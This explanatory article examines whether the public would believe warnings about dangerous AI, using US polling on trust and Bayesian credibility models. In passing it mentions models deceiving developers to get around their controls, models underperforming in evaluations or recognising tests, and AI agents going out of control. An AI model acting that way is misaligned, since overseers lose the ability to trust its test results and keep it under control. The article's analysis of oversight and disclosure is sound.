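# Low institutional trust and the credibility of warnings about AI risk

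## What does a warning about dangerous AI need in order to be believed?

Institutional trust is people's expectation that an institution will do its job competently and honestly, even though they cannot check. Warnings about artificial intelligence depend on it because almost nobody can verify them. When an AI model deceives the people running it, helps a user with a step towards a weapon, or breaks into a computer system that nobody told it to access, the evidence is usually in a company's records. The public learns of it from the company, scientists, a government or journalists, and in surveys, many people say they distrust all four. Most people could therefore dismiss a real danger even after it was made public.

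People may not believe genuine evidence of dangerous AI behaviour if they distrust those who report it, and even if they believe it, they may not act on it. This problem is sharpest with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the newest systems are the ones their makers understand least. A string of incidents in 2026 made it a practical concern.

### From a danger to a response

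A warning has to pass through five steps: detection, disclosure, relay, belief and action. The losses at each step compound. If four in five warnings survived each step (an invented figure for illustration), about one in three would survive all five. The public never hears about dangers that go undetected or undisclosed, so it has no warning to judge in those cases.

The public depends mainly on AI companies to detect incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers run automated filters over their models' inputs and outputs, pass flagged conversations to slower and more thorough checks, and periodically search their logs for failures that the filters missed. These checks still miss some incidents, and the paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of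 incidents. Some harms are so spread out that only the people affected will notice them, and these become known through complaints, police reports or news stories. Governments also find some problems themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

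Beyond what the law requires, disclosure is again largely the company's decision. California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to a state emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition. The European Union's AI Act sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, but ties them to harm that has already happened, so they don't cover near misses. Reports under these rules go first to officials, not the public. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide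 fell outside any incident reporting framework.

Hardly anyone reads technical reports, so the next step, relay, is mostly done by journalists, along with the politicians and commentators who pick up their stories. Any of them can be the messenger, the person or body from whom an audience hears the warning. Governments and scientists also relay warnings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists official risk warnings and public information channels among its indicators of a country's capacity for early warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts with an advisory panel drawn from over 30 countries, gathers scattered findings into an assessment that policymakers can use.

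Most listeners rely on institutions to decide whether to believe a warning. Few can judge whether a test result means what a company or a newspaper takes it to mean, so they look to scientists and other independent experts. Governments can then respond by restricting or investigating, and the companies themselves can repair, delay or withdraw a model. The company is therefore involved in the first, second and last steps. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls AI companies "the messengers of risk" and argues that, with no government ready to act, they may have to manage that risk too.

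### Why so much rests on testimony

People who hear a flood warning depend on experts, but they can also look at the river, several agencies measure the same rain, and within days everyone knows whether the forecast was right. There are few such checks on evidence of dangerous AI behaviour, which tends to come from safety evaluations, system cards or incident disclosures.

A safety evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. The developer or an outside group may run it before or after release. One test might check whether the model can guide a novice through part of the work of making a weapon. Another might put the model in a situation where deceiving its operators would help it finish a task.

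A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, covering tests, known limitations and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, describes evaluations run before the model's release.

An incident disclosure describes a case in which the failure or misuse of an AI system caused harm or could have. Both developers and governments publish them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites one from Anthropic, dated 30 July 2026, and one from the UK AI Security Institute, dated 4 August.

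Any of these is hard for an outsider to check, because the underlying material is private. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, but the *International AI Safety Report* notes that much of this stays undisclosed. Some of the reasons are legitimate, such as trade secrets and security. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so an outsider may not have access to the model in question, and building a comparable one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that card, because those results depended on in-house testing tools, very large computing budgets or model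 settings that the public cannot use. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

Full access would not settle the matter for most people, because interpreting the results takes expertise. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what a model will do in the world. A model that behaves alarmingly in a staged scenario might never do so in ordinary use, and one that behaves well might have recognised the test. Researchers have seen models underperform in evaluations compared with other settings. An honest developer and an honest critic can therefore disagree about whether the same result is a warning at all. They also have little time to argue before the next model appears. The card for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a more capable model,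 which it released as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, followed on 1 September.

A warning's credibility also depends on who publishes it. The firm that sells a product is very often the main source on whether it is dangerous. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), company statements may benefit from inside access but lack the credibility of a source with no stake in the answer. Outside assessors, who may have no stake, often lack that access. When a company does let outsiders in, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence what they examine, when, and what they publish. Readers therefore cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding.

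Missing safety information is easier to spot than safety information that has been played down. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the shorter documents from which system cards developed, and found that technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. This does not prove concealment, since a small developer may have run no safety tests. Simula judged that Anthropic had reported declines in safety but played them down under a reassuring headline. Such a disclosure would pass a check for completeness but might still fail to warn readers.

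### Trust, and whether the source deserves it

If the evidence is mostly testimony, a listener has to judge the people testifying. Research on this usually starts from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Where you can monitor and punish, you can cooperate without trust. The paper separates trust from the perceptions that produce it, and reduces the many candidates in the literature to ability, benevolence and integrity.

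Ability means skill within a particular domain. An AI company may be extremely good at measuring its own model but have no special skill in judging how the model will affect a power grid or an election. Benevolence is how much the listener thinks the speaker wants to do them good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the perception that the speaker holds to principles the listener finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether the speaker's words match their deeds.

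Because the principles must be acceptable to the audience, integrity in this sense depends on the audience as well as the speaker. Two people could agree on every fact about a company or a government agency and still disagree about its integrity, because they differ on what it ought to stand for. This is one way political disagreement can turn into disagreement about who is telling the truth.

A perceived lack of any one of the three can undermine trust. Someone might believe that a company knows its model better than anyone else but doubt that it would admit to a serious fault. The same person might think a regulator is honest but assume that it lacks the necessary expertise. Praising the company's engineers or giving the regulator a code of ethics would address neither doubt.

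The model needs some care when applied to institutions, because Mayer and colleagues built it for one individual's trust in another at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers, too, have mostly studied trust between persons. Benevolence is the hardest part of the model to apply to institutions. A mentor can be fond of a protégé, but an AI company has never met most of the people it might warn, so for them the question becomes something like whether the company cares about the public when caring is expensive. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before there is much evidence of benevolence, and that people rely on their general readiness to trust when they know nothing about the other party. If this also holds for institutions, it should apply strongly to AI developers and safety institutes, which most people know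 only by name.

Source credibility is the extent to which an audience thinks a source knows the truth and will tell it. The idea goes back to persuasion experiments at Yale by Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley, who in 1953 divided it into expertise and the absence of a motive to lie. A company reporting on its own product has expertise but also an obvious motive to lie.

All of this concerns perception. Trustworthiness, whether an institution deserves the trust, is a separate thing. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, make the point about AI systems themselves: a system can be trustworthy without people seeing it as such, and people can see it as trustworthy when it is not. The same holds for the institutions that report on those systems. (Trusting a chatbot to answer a question and trusting its maker to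 admit a danger are also different attitudes, and one person can hold either without the other.)

People can disbelieve a true warning or believe a false one, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill illustrates each mistake with an old story. Cassandra told the truth and nobody believed her. The shepherd boy cried wolf, and O'Neill (2002) points out in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that his false alarms deceived people repeatedly before he lost his sheep. Raising trust across the board would help both Cassandra and the boy, so O'Neill rejects it as a goal. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls more trust "a stupid aim" and proposes that people place and refuse trust intelligently. To do that, they have to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. In her Gresham College lecture on audit, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she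 adds that misplaced trust is valuable to people who set out to deceive others.

O'Neill's argument suggests that publishing more, the usual remedy for low trust, can fail or even backfire. She holds that people need trust because guarantees are never complete. An auditor can check the accounts and someone else can check the auditor, but at some point people just have to trust. They can do this well if they are able to trace a claim to its source and test it by asking questions and seeing how the answers hold up. Large amounts of material that they cannot check don't give them that chance, and may make them more cynical. A system card is this kind of material for most of the public.

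The public may never be able to test claims about AI, which makes her standard hard to meet, but she suggests two ways around this. Institutions can account for themselves to people with the time and experience to assess the evidence, who then report on it. They can also make themselves vulnerable, like the shop she trusts because it promises to take back her socks with no questions asked, which could cost it money. The public still has to decide whether to trust the assessors. But ordinary people have some hope of judging whether an assessor is independent and has been right before, while they mostly can't judge whether an evaluation shows what the company thinks it shows.

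### Believing is not acting

Everett and colleagues adopt Mayer's model, in which a perception of trustworthiness leads to an attitude of trust, which leads to trusting behaviour. They stress that the last link often fails. People report trusting a system but do not use it, or call it untrustworthy but follow its advice. O'Neill noticed a similar mismatch with institutions in general. People tell pollsters that they distrust the police but call them when trouble threatens, so she regards what people do as better evidence of trust than what they say.

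That test is hard to apply to AI warnings. A person who distrusts the water company can buy bottled water, but nobody can privately opt out of an AI system that attacks a hospital's computers. O'Neill grants that where people have no choice, their behaviour reveals little about whether they trust. Someone who fully believes a warning about frontier AI may carry on as before because they cannot pass a law, order an inspection or delay a release themselves.

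Regulators and companies can also act before the public believes a warning. A regulator that receives a confidential incident report can order a fix before the incident becomes public, and a company can withdraw a model based on its own tests. Officials who don't need to wait for public belief still face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose useless or harmful rules, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. The most capable systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years, so even a warning that everyone eventually believes could come too late to be useful.

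## How much do people trust the institutions that would warn them about AI?

Americans trust scientists far more than most other likely sources of a warning about AI. About three-quarters say they have confidence in scientists, while only about a quarter trust the leaders of AI companies, and fewer still trust the federal government to do what is right. A third or nearly two-thirds trust the news media, depending on how the pollster words the question. Democrats and Republicans also differ in whom they trust, and their trust in the federal government shifts when the presidency changes hands.

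The most important question here is whether people would believe a given institution if it announced that an AI system had behaved dangerously, but pollsters rarely ask it. They usually ask how much people trust an institution in general, or how well it would manage AI. In one survey, pollsters came closer by asking whose verification would persuade people that information is factual, and the results were less bleak than the headline figures on distrust.

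### Scientists, government and the news media

In October 2025, 77% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, according to Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, who surveyed 5,111 adults for the Pew Research Center. The question, which Pew Research Center (2026) published with the full results, asks about confidence in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". On the same question, 47% had confidence in journalists, 37% in business leaders and 27% in elected officials. The figure for scientists was 90% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters.)

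Americans' confidence in scientists stood at 87% in April 2020. Among Republicans, it fell by 22 points before the end of 2021 and has barely moved since, while Democrats' views have hardly changed. In *The surprising truth about trust in science*, a *Nature* feature, Pearson (2026) argues that the data do not support the common belief that trust in science has collapsed. The overall American figures fit that argument, but Republicans have not regained the confidence they lost. Pearson also cites a British survey from January 2026 in which only 40% of people thought the science information they hear is "generally true". That result is worse, but a lot of the science information people hear doesn't come from scientists.

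It is less clear how much of this goodwill extends to AI scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has found that Americans view them less favourably than climate scientists. Many AI researchers also work for the companies whose products they study, and people who tell pollsters they trust scientists may well be picturing a different kind of scientist. Working at a university would help with some audiences more than others. In June 2026, 50% of Democrats but 23% of Republicans told Gallup (2026) that they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education.

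Americans trust the federal government much less. In September 2025, 17% said they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time", down from 22% a year earlier. Bell (2025) notes in *Public Trust in Government* that this is one of the lowest readings since the National Election Study first asked the question in 1958. Another pollster, RMG Research, asked voters a similar question in May 2026, and 24% chose one of the two most trusting answers, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans don’t trust Trump — or any federal government institution* (2026).

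Few people say they trust the government's information, which is a separate question from whether they trust its decisions. AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August for *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Only 11% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what federal agencies tell them about the government. The figure was 18% in 2024, but it was 14% in 2019 and 13% in 2020, so 2024 may have been unusually high. Trust in federal information on specific subjects also fell after 2024, for instance from 25% to 15% on jobs and unemployment.

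Two polls of Americans' trust in the news media in September 2026 differed by 29 points. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 33% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media. *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 62% of 5,193 adults had a lot of trust or some trust in the information they get from national news organisations.

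The Gallup and Pew results can both be right. Gallup's question, quoted in Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* (2025), is about confidence in the mass media to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". Someone who thinks reporters get their facts right but leave out half the story could reasonably answer no to Gallup and yes to Pew. Pew's "some" trust is also a lower standard than Gallup's "a fair amount", and the words "mass media" may remind people of the channel they like least. Pew's question is more relevant to AI warnings because it is about trust in information. Pew also found that people trust local news organisations more than national ones, and that 75% of adults, including 69% of Republicans, have at least some trust in the information they get from local ones.

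Both series have fallen over the long run but rose in 2026. Gallup found that trust in the media fell from between 68% and 72% in the 1970s to between 51% and 55% in the late 1990s and early 2000s, then to a record low of 28% in 2025. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the recovery since then mainly to Republicans, whose trust rose from 8% to 22% in a year. Democrats' trust was almost unchanged at 50%. Gallup finished interviewing a week before the White House banned several outlets, so the figures don't reflect any reaction to the ban.

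Confidence has fallen for most other institutions too. Each June, Gallup asks people whether they have a great deal, quite a lot, some or very little confidence in each institution on a list. In 2026 it interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone. According to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, an average of 27% chose one of the top two answers across 14 institutions, one point above the record low of 2023. Between 1998 and 2026, confidence in television news fell from 34% to 14%, in newspapers from 33% to 17%, and in Congress from 28% to 9%. Confidence has sometimes recovered after a steep drop, but rarely to its previous level.

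### AI companies and their regulators

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Of all respondents, 45% had no trust at all and only 3% had a lot. The poll followed warnings about AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) going out of control, so some of the distrust could be a reaction to recent news.

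Larger surveys ask about the companies rather than the people who run them. Pew interviewed 5,119 adults in February and published the results in June in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. More people, 67%, lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62%. Supporters of both parties doubted the government more than the companies. This makes it harder to assume that people who don't believe a company would believe a government agency instead.

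The total for companies was unchanged, but the parties moved in opposite directions. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in them. By 2026, the figures were 53% and 65%. Republicans also have more confidence than Democrats in large technology companies in general. In Gallup's June poll, 29% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in these companies. The overall figure was 20%, down from 32% in 2020. The share of Americans with very little or no confidence in them rose from 32% to 41% in a single year, and Gallup notes that no other institution on its list had a comparable increase.

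Ten years ago, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think well of technology companies. The Harris Poll (2026) describes a steady reversal since 2024, which it connects to Democrats' worries about jobs, the environment and concentrated wealth as the industry moved into AI. In the company rankings that Harris compiles with the news site Axios, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher (Axios, 2026). A warning from OpenAI would therefore have started with roughly equal standing in both parties two years ago, but would now start with lower standing among Democrats.

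However, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group. The share fell from 31% to 27% among all adults and from 30% to 20% among those under 30. The question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank or an employer, so the answers are only a rough guide to what people think of the companies that build the models.

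### Trust in government follows the presidency

In May 2024, with Joe Biden as president, 33% of liberal Democrats and 7% of conservative Republicans trusted the government in Washington to do what is right at least most of the time. By September 2025, with Donald Trump in office, trust had fallen to 5% among liberal Democrats and risen to 26% among conservative Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in government by party and ideology*. Trust also fell among moderate Democrats and rose among moderate Republicans. *Public trust in U.S. government falls near record low, Pew finds* (2025) reported that trust among Democrats as a whole was down to 9%.

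A survey by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on the federal workforce, found an even larger jump among Republicans, whose trust in the government rose from 10% to 42% in a year. Among Democrats, 31% still said they trusted it (Silva, 2025, *Only 1 in 3 Americans trust the government, survey finds*). The levels differ from Pew's, but both surveys found more trust among Republicans than Democrats after the change of president.

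Opinions about AI regulation changed in the same way. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Some of this change may be sensible, since a new administration appoints different officials and can reverse its predecessor's policies. But it also means that a federal testing body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could do the same work equally well under two presidents and face different sceptics under each.

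The pattern extends beyond government. Since Trump's return, Gallup has found Republicans 13 points more confident than Democrats on average across nine institutions it has long tracked, the widest gap on record. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the two parties' confidence was similar whichever party held the White House. In Gallup's first readings of Trump's second term, in 2025, Democrats' average confidence fell five points to 26% and Republicans' rose nine points to 37%.

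Holding the presidency doesn't make a party's supporters very trusting, though. Even among conservative Republicans, only about a quarter said in September 2025 that they trusted Washington most of the time. Some kinds of trust also don't change with elections. The party gap in confidence in scientists has stayed about the same in every survey by Kennedy and Kikuchi's team at Pew since 2021, under both presidents. A testing body's reputation might therefore be steadier if people see it as part of the scientific world rather than the administration, although it would still be weaker among Republicans.

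### What questions about trust leave out

The earlier distinction between ability, benevolence and integrity helps to sort the polls. Pew's question about regulating AI "effectively" is mostly about ability, and its question about scientists acting in the public's interest is mostly about benevolence. Gallup's media question is closest to integrity. YouGov's 13 November question about major AI companies, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), had respondents give a single overall rating, so each had to decide which of these qualities to rate.

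None of the AI questions above measures whether people think the institution would tell the truth about a danger. Someone may doubt that the government can regulate AI because Congress moves slowly, but still accept a test result from a government laboratory. Someone who expects an AI company to put profit before safety has good reason to doubt its assurance that a model is safe. They have much less reason to doubt its warning that its own model is dangerous, unless they think the company is exaggerating to attract attention.

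People who distrust a source don't necessarily think it lies. In a December 2025 Echelon Insights poll, discussed in Radcliffe and Burton's *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* (2026), 47% of respondents did not trust the government's economic statistics. Of this group, 60% said the numbers don't capture the experience of real people, and 35%, or about one in six of all respondents, said the government fakes or manipulates them. Similarly, someone might accept that an AI test took place as described but doubt that it has much to do with how people use the model.

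Trust also depends on the subject. In the AP-NORC survey, 48% of adults had little or no trust in what their state government tells them about government. Yet 67% trusted state and local governments to report election results accurately, more than trusted any other source on that subject. This is encouraging for AI warnings, because it suggests that a body with a narrow and familiar job can earn more trust than its parent institution. (It took a long time for vote counting to become familiar, and no AI testing body has had that long.)

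Headline figures can also make distrust look more absolute than it is when they leave out moderate trust. In AP-NORC polling, only 11% of Americans had a high level of trust in information from federal agencies, but another 33% had a moderate amount. Radcliffe and Burton point out that most mainstream news sources have at least moderate trust from a majority.

The closest of these questions to an AI warning is AP-NORC's on verification. AP-NORC asked people how likely they are to consider information factual if a particular kind of institution has verified it. For scientists, 49% said extremely or very likely, compared with 39% for academic institutions, 19% for federal agencies, 17% for the media and 13% for businesses. But only a minority said they were unlikely to accept the information, whichever institution had verified it: 16% for scientists, 18% for academic institutions, 35% for federal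 agencies, and 42% each for the media and businesses. The rest chose "moderately likely". This suggests that most Americans would not dismiss a claim just because an institution they rate poorly had backed it, though they might want a second source before relying on it.

Verification by an AI bot or agent did worse than anything else on the list. Two-thirds of respondents said they would be unlikely to consider information verified this way factual, so companies that use AI systems to check other AI systems may struggle to persuade the public with the results.

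This question doesn't mention AI, and a business that verifies somebody else's claim is in a different position from one reporting on its own product. It also asks people to predict their own behaviour, which they may not do well. Only 12% said they would be extremely or very likely to consider information factual if it came from someone they agree with politically, but trust in government changes sharply with the president's party, so politics probably affects people's judgement more than they notice or admit. Scientists' advantage has also shrunk since 2020, when 63% of respondents were extremely or very likely to accept what scientists had verified.

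### How the possible messengers compare

The table shows overall trust in institutions that might announce or relay a warning, along with the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the two parties' supporters. The rows come from different questions, so small differences between them mean little. Pew includes independents who lean towards a party in that party's figures, while Gallup groups independents separately, which tends to make its gaps larger. Party figures are also less precise than totals. Gallup's June poll has a margin of error of four points for all adults, and it would be about seven points for a group a third as large.

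Scientists and local news organisations are the only messengers here that clear majorities of both parties trust. Exactly half of Republicans trust national news organisations. Trust in the military, which might warn about AI-enabled cyberattacks, is high overall but differs by 46 points between the parties in Gallup's poll. Both parties distrust social media sites about equally.

| Possible messenger | What the question measured | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap | Source and survey date |
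|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Confidence that they act in the public's interest | 77% | 65% | 90% | 25, Democrats more trusting | Kennedy and Kikuchi, October 2025 |
| Local news organisations | At least some trust in their information | 75% | 69% | 81% | 12, Democrats more trusting | Pew Research Center, September 2026 |
| National news organisations | At least some trust in their information | 62% | 50% | 73% | 23, Democrats more trusting | Pew Research Center, September 2026 |
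| The military | A great deal or quite a lot of confidence | 61% | 88% | 42% | 46, Republicans more trusting | Gallup, June 2026 |
| Higher education | A great deal or quite a lot of confidence | 38% | 23% | 50% | 27, Democrats more trusting | Gallup, June 2026 |
| Social media sites | At least some trust in their information | 38% | 37% | 40% | 3, Democrats more trusting | Pew Research Center, September 2026 |
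| Mass media in general | Trust to report fully, accurately and fairly | 33% | 22% | 50% | 28, Democrats more trusting | Fischer, September 2026 |
| The presidency | A great deal or quite a lot of confidence | 27% | 74% | 4% | 70, Republicans more trusting | Gallup, June 2026 |
| Large technology companies | A great deal or quite a lot of confidence | 20% | 29% | 13% | 16, Republicans more trusting | Gallup, June 2026 |
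| Federal government | Trust to do what is right at least most of the time | 17% | 25–26% | 9% | 16–17, Republicans more trusting | Bell and Pew Research Center, September 2025 |
| US companies, on AI | Confidence to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% lack it | 53% lack it | 65% lack it | 12, Republicans more trusting | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 |
| US government, on AI | Confidence to regulate AI effectively | 67% lack it | 61% lack it | 74% lack it | 13, Republicans more trusting | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 |

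## When is it reasonable to disbelieve a warning?

Someone who distrusts an institution may still have good reason to believe a particular warning from it. This depends on how likely the institution would be to issue the warning if the danger were real, compared with how likely it would be to issue it anyway. A listener who estimates both can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to work out how much the warning should change their mind. Reasonable people can follow this rule and still dismiss a true warning, or draw opposite conclusions from the same one. Psychologists disagree about how much real disbelief is reasonable in this sense.

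### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and then hears a warning from a source she considers honest and fairly accurate. She expects such a source to warn about 90% of dangerous systems and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. (All the figures in this example are imaginary.)

Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 100 would be dangerous, and the source would warn about 90 of them. It would also warn about 90 of the 900 safe ones. Half of its warnings would be true, so she should now put the chance of danger at 50%. The chance is no higher, even though the source is right nine times out of ten, because she started out thinking that most systems are safe, which gives the source far more chances to raise a false alarm than a true one.

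The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the warning indicates danger. It is the chance of a warning if the danger is real divided by the chance of a warning if it isn't. Here that is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Under Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies her starting odds by this number, so odds of 1 to 9 become 9 to 9, a 50% chance that the danger is real.

Now suppose she thinks the source profits from alarm. She still expects it to warn about 90% of dangerous systems, but also about 60% of safe ones. Only 90 of its 630 warnings would be true, so a warning should raise her belief to just 14%. She might also suspect the source of hiding real dangers that would hurt its sales and advertising imaginary ones that make its products sound powerful. If she expects it to warn about 50% of dangerous systems and 70% of safe ones, a warning should lower her belief to 7%.

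Finally, the source might have a lot to lose by warning. It would then keep quiet about some real dangers but rarely raise a false alarm. If it warns about 50% of dangerous systems and 2% of safe ones, a warning should raise her belief that the system is dangerous to 74%.

| What the listener thinks of the source | Warns if the system is dangerous | Warns if it is safe | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
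|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and fairly accurate | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% | 1% |
| Profits from alarm | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Warns more when there is no danger | 50% | 70% | 0.7 | 7% | 16% |
| Pays a high price for warning | 50% | 2% | 25 | 74% | 5% |

The two kinds of distrust in the middle rows differ greatly. If people doubt a source's motives, its warning is weak evidence of danger, but still evidence. A warning should reassure only someone who expects the source to warn more often when there is no danger than when there is, which is a strong assumption to make about any source.

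The last column gives her belief if the source could have warned but didn't. Of the four sources, the one that loses a lot by warning is the most convincing when it does warn. But it stays silent about half of the real dangers, so its silence is less reassuring than an honest source's.

### Advice from someone with a stake

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied how much an adviser can credibly tell a listener when the two want different things and lying carries no direct penalty. In a simple version of their model, the size of a danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows the number. The listener wants to match the response to the number, while the adviser wants a response 10 points stronger. If the listener took exact figures at face value, the adviser would add 10 to each. The listener would expect this and subtract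 10, the adviser would add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

An adviser can still send a cruder message credibly. With a gap of 10 points, the adviser can at most tell the listener whether the danger is below or above 30. The listener responds to "low" with 15 and to "high" with 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. An adviser who knows that the true value is 20 would like a response of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, and so has no reason to exaggerate. As the gap in interests widens, the adviser can credibly convey less detail, and at 25 points none at all. The listener would then be right to ignore the adviser, even if the adviser knows the truth and is telling it.

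In 1998, the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins examined how voters who know little about policy can learn from people who know more. They argued that the listener has to think the speaker knows the answer and has a reason to be truthful. That reason can be shared interests, a penalty for lying, a real chance that someone will check, or a visible sacrifice the speaker makes in order to speak. The listener doesn't have to like the speaker or think well of their character.

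In the example, a penalty for false alarms might cut the share of safe systems that the profiteering source warns about from 60% to 10%. Its warnings would then be as informative as the honest source's. But a listener has reason to trust them more only if they know about the penalty and expect someone to enforce it, and most Americans lack confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively.

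### Warnings that cost the speaker something

An admission against interest is a statement that harms the speaker's own interests and is more believable for that reason. American courts sometimes accept second-hand testimony that they would otherwise exclude if the original statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true.

The bottom row of the table describes an admission of this kind. It is persuasive almost entirely because the listener sees only a 2% chance that the source would say this about a safe system. If a company announces that its own model is dangerous, one listener may think it is giving up sales, and raise their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 74%. Another may think, as some critics of AI firms do, that talk of danger is good for business, and raise theirs only to 14%. Both agree that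 the company knows its product, but they disagree about whether it benefits from the warning.

A speaker can help settle that disagreement by letting the audience see what the speaker is giving up, but not just by insisting that the admission hurts. A company that withdraws a profitable model gives up revenue, and outsiders can confirm that the model is gone. A company that publishes an alarming test result and releases the model the same day gives up much less, and may even gain publicity.

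The trouble a warning brings its source also has to deter false warnings more than true ones. Suppose this trouble led the honest source to issue only half as many warnings, covering 45% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio would still be 9, so the public would hear about fewer dangers and have no more reason to believe the warnings it did hear.

An admission is striking partly because nobody expected it from that speaker. *Breaking Through the Information Bubble* (Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on media sources in which people received identical information about the likely outcome of the 2024 presidential election. It documents a role for surprise in how they revised their beliefs. But a surprising admission doesn't necessarily hurt the speaker. A partisan outlet's report of bad news for its own side is surprising even if the outlet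 loses nothing by publishing it.

### A thousand signatures

Several warnings are stronger evidence than one if the people giving them reached their conclusions separately. If two honest sources of the kind in the top row both warn, their likelihood ratios multiply to 81 and the listener's belief rises from 10% to 90%. Ten less trustworthy but independent sources, each of which would warn about 90% of dangerous systems and 60% of safe ones, would raise it from 10% to 87% if all ten warned.

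But suppose a thousand people with the same employer sign an open letter. If the employer's interests would have led the whole group to sign in 60% of safe cases, the thousand signatures provide exactly as much evidence as one, and her belief rises only to 14%.

The shared motive matters even if she only suspects it. If she thinks there is one chance in five that it would have produced the letter without any danger, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 5, however many people sign and however expert they are, and her belief can't rise above 36%. To get past that limit, the organisers would do better to recruit a few people with different interests, for instance from a field that gains nothing from AI, than another thousand colleagues. Similarly, ten newspapers that report one company's statement give the public only one source's testimony.

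### How one warning can drive two honest people apart

The listeners in the table all began at 10%, heard the same warning and finished between 7% and 74%, though none of them reasoned badly. CAS LMU Munich's *Polarization and disagreement* points out that small differences in background beliefs can grow into large differences of opinion even when no one treats the evidence with bias, and that those beliefs may be only about how reliable the sources are.

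Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, argue that this kind of divergence can be rational, although psychologists have often treated it as a sign of irrationality. In one of their examples, two people glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. They draw opposite conclusions about which player is stronger because they disagree about who is playing white.

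Jern and colleagues then set a stricter test, in which two people agree on how every kind of evidence comes about and differ only in their starting beliefs. If the evidence depends only on the danger itself, both people's beliefs must shift in the same direction. Their beliefs can shift in opposite directions only if something else also affects the evidence, as a source's motives affect a warning.

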